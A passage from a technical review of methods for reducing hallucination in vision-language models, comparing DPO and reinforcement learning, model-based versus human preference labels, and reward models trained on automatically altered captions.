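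*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* has a more suitable design for this comparison in some respects. It includes PPO and RLOO as well as DPO, and it reports keeping the base model and data fixed. But reinforcement learning also needs a reward model, and online DPO gets additional judgments from a larger VLM, so the methods do not all use the same information or resources even when they start with the same data.

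Comparisons with LLaVA-RLHF are even weaker evidence about PPO. Yu, Xu and colleagues list its 7-billion-parameter version under LLaVA-1.5 and report hallucinations in 46.6% of its AMBER descriptions, compared with 11.4% for OPA-DPO. But LLaVA-RLHF started from LLaVA-SFT+ and learned from different labels, so OPA-DPO's better result could come from the base model, the labels or the algorithm.

A further problem is that the main results for OPA-DPO, OSCAR and Yu, Xu and colleagues' method all come from an older model, LLaVA-1.5. Nam and Jeong also tested ViPSy on four newer models, where the average hallucination score fell by only 12% to 25%, compared with 85% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. OPA-DPO, one of the best methods on LLaVA-1.5, lowered the combined score for Qwen2.5-VL-7B's descriptions. SCAPO still raised the AMBER score of the newer Qwen3-VL, but by 2.8 points, compared with 6.3 for Qwen2.5-VL.

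For now, the evidence supports choosing the data before the algorithm. A developer with a reliable way to judge whole answers can start with DPO on the model's own answers, which is simpler to run and easier to inspect than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning becomes more attractive when individual claims can be checked easily, as SCAPO does with object labels. In Long and colleagues' tests on AMBER descriptions, the DPO methods scored between 67.8 and 77.7 and the reinforcement learning methods between 61.1 and 82.8. The best methods of each type were about five points apart, a smaller gap than the spread within either group.

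## Can a reward model be trained without human comparisons?

DPO and reinforcement learning both need judgments about which answers are better grounded. Sun and colleagues paid people to make these judgments. Developers can get them more cheaply by asking a strong VLM to judge the answers, or by writing a worse version of a good answer so that they know in advance which of the two is better.

### Labels from a stronger model

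*VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) replaced human annotators with GPT-4V. Its dataset has 82,400 prompts about 67,000 images. At least four VLMs, drawn at random from a pool of 12, answered each prompt. The pool included GPT-4V itself and both sizes of LLaVA-RLHF. Given the image, GPT-4V rated each answer for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics, and gave a reason for each rating. This produced 399,400 preference pairs. At 0.4 cents per prompt, the ratings cost about $330, a fifteenth of what Sun and colleagues spent on 10,000 pairs.

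Li, Xie and colleagues averaged the three ratings to pick the preferred answer in each pair. An answer rated 3 for faithfulness and 5 for the other two criteria averages 4.3, so it is preferred to one rated 2 for helpfulness and 5 for the others, which averages 4.0. Sun and colleagues' annotators, who had to consider hallucination first, would have chosen the more faithful answer. GPT-4V may also not judge the criteria separately. Its helpfulness and faithfulness ratings were distributed almost identically, and the researchers suspect that it gives an answer a higher faithfulness rating when the answer seems helpful.

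On 200 pairs of answers, GPT-4V agreed with people 76% of the time, as often as people agreed with each other. On 200 pairs from prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, and people agreed with each other 69% of the time. Li, Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V can stand in for human annotators. But each figure has a margin of error of about six points, and both GPT-4V and the people judged which answer was better overall, not which hallucinated less. In the disagreements the researchers publish, GPT-4V had misjudged the image or given contradictory reasons. They also warn that it may favor long but inaccurate answers.

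DPO on these pairs raised the MMHal-Bench score of Qwen-VL-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter VLM, from 2.89 to 3.02, a small change on a 96-question benchmark. In a more informative comparison, training one copy of the model on 1,400 human-labeled pairs from RLHF-V reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on two broader tests. Training another copy on 1,400 pairs labeled by GPT-4V improved general skills and left the MMHal-Bench score about the same.

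The human labels did better on hallucination, even though the paper presents AI labels as superior overall. The test doesn't isolate the effect of who did the labeling, because RLHF-V's pairs are minimal corrections while the others are whole answers from different models. The small sample also put GPT-4V's labels at a disadvantage, because they had little effect until training used at least a fifth of the dataset, about 16,500 prompts. A developer can easily afford that many at 0.4 cents each.

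### Newer judges, and how often they agree with people

Several 2026 papers report how often a model's judgments matched human ones. *HALP* (2026) used GPT-4 to label hallucinations and checked the labels against the consensus of three experts. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) compared three judges on 100 answers about satellite or aerial images. *RECAP* (2026) had models score how well a VLM's reasoning was grounded in an image. *Modality Maturity Index* (2026) had a Gemini model mark text, images and other outputs as correct or incorrect, and reports a chance-corrected score of 0.41, which converts to about 71% agreement.

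| Source | Judge | Question | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Xie and colleagues | GPT-4V | Which answer is better? | 76% |
| *HALP* | GPT-4 | Does the answer hallucinate? | 97% |
| *Seeing Clearly without Training* | GPT-5.2 | Does the answer hallucinate? | 95% |
| *Seeing Clearly without Training* | Qwen3-max | Does the answer hallucinate? | 75% |
| *Seeing Clearly without Training* | Gemini-3-pro | Does the answer hallucinate? | 67% |
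| *RECAP* | GPT-4V, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Max | Which reasoning is better grounded? | 72% |
| *Modality Maturity Index* | A Gemini model | Is the output correct? | About 71% |

The questions have different levels of chance agreement, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The two highest figures come from yes/no questions about hallucination. In HALP, the experts also agreed with each other almost perfectly, which suggests that most cases were clear.

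A clear question isn't enough, though. On the same 100 answers, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-pro differed by 28 points, far more than chance would explain. A vote among judges might not expose a poor one, because the three judges generally agreed with their majority more than with people.

An agreement rate also doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to decide whether a model's explanations were grounded in an image. The judge disagreed with the human majority 42 times, and in 33 of these it rejected an explanation that people accepted. Of the 247 explanations it accepted, people accepted 238, or 96%. A strict judge like this is useful for selecting good training answers because it accepts few bad ones, although it also rejects some good ones. The paper estimates that the judge costs 1.7 cents per explanation,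 compared with 60 cents for three people who each spend a minute on it.

### The case for human labels

MM-RLHF (Zhang et al.) argues that models can't replace human annotators for some questions. One example asks for the length of a line in a diagram that doesn't give enough information to calculate it. Two VLMs answered anyway, and the GPT-4o annotator ranked one of the wrong answers first, while the human annotator pointed out that the question had no solution. Another example asks about something that isn't in the image. All the VLMs answered as if it were there, and the paper says the model annotator tends to choose whichever answer is closest to its own understanding. Human annotators rejected all the answers and wrote a correct one.

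These examples are relevant to hallucination because they have false or missing premises, like the question about the strawberry jam. A judge that would have named a flavor itself may reward an answer that names one.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that models overlook small errors in long answers, but their test doesn't support this. On 170 pairs ranked by people, GPT-4o chose correctly in 95% of those with long answers, compared with 56% for short answers, 69% for multiple-choice questions and 74% overall.

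Their trained reward model, which has 7 billion parameters, scored 85% on the same test. It first writes a critique of an answer and then gives the answer a score. The researchers compared several ways of training it:

| Training or input | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Scores only, no critiques | 75% |
| Critiques copied from annotators' short comments | 79% |
| Critiques that GPT-4o expanded from those comments | 85% |
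| The same model, given human comments when it scores | 93% |

The gain from 75% to 85% depended on people identifying what was wrong and a model explaining it at greater length. The 93% is less surprising, since a comment that describes an answer's mistakes nearly reveals its rank. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, which favors the trained model over GPT-4o. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, which came from elsewhere, the order reversed, with GPT-4o getting 68% right and the trained model 50%.

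Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on the 120,000 carefully human-labeled pairs, but this also did little to reduce hallucination. The model's MMHal-Bench score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but it hallucinated in 38.5% of its answers both before and after training. The share of its descriptions with a hallucinated object fell only from 44.0% to 41.7%. The dataset covers safety, mathematics, charts and much else, so it was not focused on improving grounding.

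### Learning from altered captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a preprint from October 2026, builds training pairs without a judge. Li, Fan and colleagues took captions from PixMo, a public collection, and had a program alter them, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one. They assume that the original caption is better than the altered copy, so nobody has to compare the two.

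About two thirds of the pairs replace words for color, number, size or position. The rest attach the end of another caption, reorder and drop sentences, or use the caption of a different image. A single processor core can produce 22,000 pairs in ten seconds.

The reward model is a frozen Qwen3-VL with one set of new weights, w:

score = w · (average of h over the answer's tokens)

Here h is the vector for a token at an intermediate layer, twelve below the top in the 32-billion-parameter version. LLaVA-RLHF's reward model used only the last token and also adjusted the network with LoRA. In the smallest version of the new model, training changes just 2,048 numbers. Each training batch has eight captions and eight altered ones, and the loss compares every original with every altered caption:

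loss = average of −log σ(0.1 × (score of original − score of altered caption))

Seven eighths of the comparisons in a batch are between an original caption and an unrelated altered one. Li, Fan and colleagues show that an ideal reward model trained on these comparisons would give each text a score proportional to log(p/q), plus a constant, where p is the text's probability among the originals and q is its probability among the altered captions. The score would therefore be higher for anything more common in the originals, whether or not it has to do with truth. Changing one word keeps the author, style and length the same, so the fact is almost the only difference the model can learn.

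A reward model learns much less from captions taken from other images, because it can reject them by noticing that the topic is wrong. A 2-billion-parameter model trained only on such pairs got 99% of them right but scored below the untrained model on Multimodal RewardBench.

The originals don't all have to be accurate. Suppose that 90% of them are and that each edit turns a true statement into a false one or the reverse. In the researchers' simplified model, the ideal score is still higher for the true version, by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

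### When a reward model learns style

Li, Fan and colleagues also trained a reward model to prefer human captions to the VLM's own captions of the same images. The model scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, where guessing would give 50%, even though people hallucinate less than VLMs. In all four tests where it picked one of 16 captions by a VLM, its picks contained hallucinations more often than captions picked at random (42% against 37% in one test).

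The reward model had learned to recognize human writing. When a VLM wrote both answers, this didn't help it judge which was true, and it apparently tended to favor the less accurate one. The same risk exists in any dataset that pairs a human reference answer with a model's answer, even if every preferred answer is accurate.

### Better than GPT-4o, with human help in one place

The 32-billion-parameter version got 72.4% of VL-RewardBench right, 6.6 percentage points more than GPT-4o. On Multimodal RewardBench and MMRB2, the difference was too small to tell which model was better. Other reward models have beaten GPT-4o by more. *Omni-Reward* reports 76.3% on VL-RewardBench for a model trained on preference data. *BaseReward* lists another, R1-Reward, at 85.7% on the hallucination pairs, compared with 81.0% for Li, Fan and colleagues' model.

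Training the new weights on 15,000 altered-caption pairs gave scores 2 to 5 points higher on VL-RewardBench than training them on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. But a model labeled RLAIF-V's pairs, so this doesn't show that altered captions are better than human comparisons. The captions were also more than twice as long as RLAIF-V's answers, which gave the reward model more text to learn from.

Human labels still had a role. Li, Fan and colleagues chose the layer by testing candidates on Multimodal RewardBench, whose labels come partly from experts. They therefore don't count that benchmark as an independent test. Using the best layer instead of the last one raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score by 5.8 points on the five categories they use for comparison. People also wrote the original captions, and the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL may have learned from human judgments.

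### Two reward models with the same score

Li, Fan and colleagues then sorted the altered captions by how much each edit lowered the caption's similarity to the image according to CLIP. They trained one reward model on the quarter with the smallest drops and one on the quarter with the largest, both with 2 billion parameters:

| Test | Smallest drops | Largest drops |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | 59.7% | 60.3% |
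| VL-RewardBench, hallucination | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| VL-RewardBench, reasoning | 63.4% | 56.8% |

They differ by 6.4 points in judging hallucination, but a developer who looked only at the first row would consider them interchangeable. It isn't clear what caused the difference. CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of all pairs the edit came after those. The small-drop group came from these pairs, so its edits were both invisible to CLIP and near the end of long captions.

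### Good at spotting edits, poor at choosing captions

The reward models trained on altered captions did not help a VLM hallucinate less. Qwen3-VL wrote 16 captions for each of several hundred COCO photographs, and a reward model picked one of the 16. Averaged over four tests, 37.1% of the VLM's ordinary captions contained a hallucinated object, compared with 39.7% of those picked by the 8-billion-parameter reward model. Perfect choices would have lowered the rate to 7.7%.

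Yet when Li, Fan and colleagues planted a single error in a caption, the reward models scored the original higher at least 93% of the time. The two results are compatible because a planted error changed the score by only 0.3 to 1.1 times its ordinary variation among the 16 captions. If two captions also differ in wording, length and choice of detail, those differences can easily outweigh one false object.

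This suggested training on the VLM's own mistakes. The researchers collected 3,462 pairs of its responses, each with one correct and one wrong response to the same prompt. About 70% came from mathematics and knowledge questions with known answers. The rest were captions that CHAIR, which checks captions against COCO's object labels, had marked as accurate or hallucinated.

After retraining on these pairs, 32.1% of the 2-billion-parameter reward model's choices contained hallucinations, 5.1 points less than ordinary output (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 7.1). A version trained without captions from one of the two prompt sets still reduced hallucinations on that set by 4.1 points. Retraining made the reward model better in use but lowered its accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 67.9% to 61.5%, and on the benchmark's hallucination pairs from about 77% to 69%.

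In the paper's tables, the retrained model's score on MMRB2's reasoning task rose slightly, from 53.3% to 54.0%, although the abstract says the model scored lower on every benchmark. A 4-billion-parameter version, retrained in a similar way, gained a point on VL-RewardBench. A developer may therefore not have to give up benchmark accuracy to get better choices.

The test behind the 5.1-point improvement was also favorable, because CHAIR both labeled the captions and measured the improvement. The result therefore covers invented COCO objects but not wrong colors, counts or positions. Li, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether the chosen captions were still as informative. CHAIR also needs object labels made by people, so this step replaces human comparisons with another kind of human annotation.

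### Does the policy improve?

Choosing among 16 captions leaves the VLM unchanged. To improve the VLM, Li, Fan and colleagues ran DPO on the 2-billion-parameter policy's own answers, with labels from three sources. One source, a control, randomly marked one of two answers as better.

| Source of labels | Captions with a hallucinated object | Mentioned objects that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 44.6% | 8.3% |
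| Random | 41.2% | 8.2% |
| 8B reward model | 39.0% | 7.9% |
| Answer keys and CHAIR | 41.4% | 7.3% |

Random labels reduced the share of captions with a hallucination about as much as CHAIR's labels did. With only 500 captions, part of each change may be due to chance. The real labels did better on the second measure, but the researchers conclude that labels added little. They did not use these reward models for reinforcement learning on captions, so we don't know how quickly a policy would learn to exploit them. Most of the selection results also come from a single training run.

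### Judgments that still need people

A program or a strong VLM can label many simple factual errors, such as an answer that gets the color of a fence wrong. People seem harder to replace when the question has a false premise. If every answer accepts the premise, choosing the best one rewards a hallucination, so someone has to write a correct answer.

People also have to decide what the labels should mean. Developers must choose whether "Apple store" is an error, and whether one false detail outweighs three useful remarks, based on what they want from a model. *Jury Duty* (2026) points out that researchers mostly validate model judges against aggregate human agreement without saying which population the judges should represent. Crowdworkers and experts can have opposite preferences, so a judge that matches one group may systematically disagree with the other.

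Finally, someone has to check the judge on the kind of images it will be used for, because three recent models ranged from 67% to 95% on the same aerial and satellite images. This takes far fewer labels than training a reward model on human comparisons. Checking 200 items would be enough to distinguish a judge that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time, and would cost $120 at the 60 cents per item that *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* estimates for three annotators. Answers with subtle errors would take longer than a minute each to check and would cost more.
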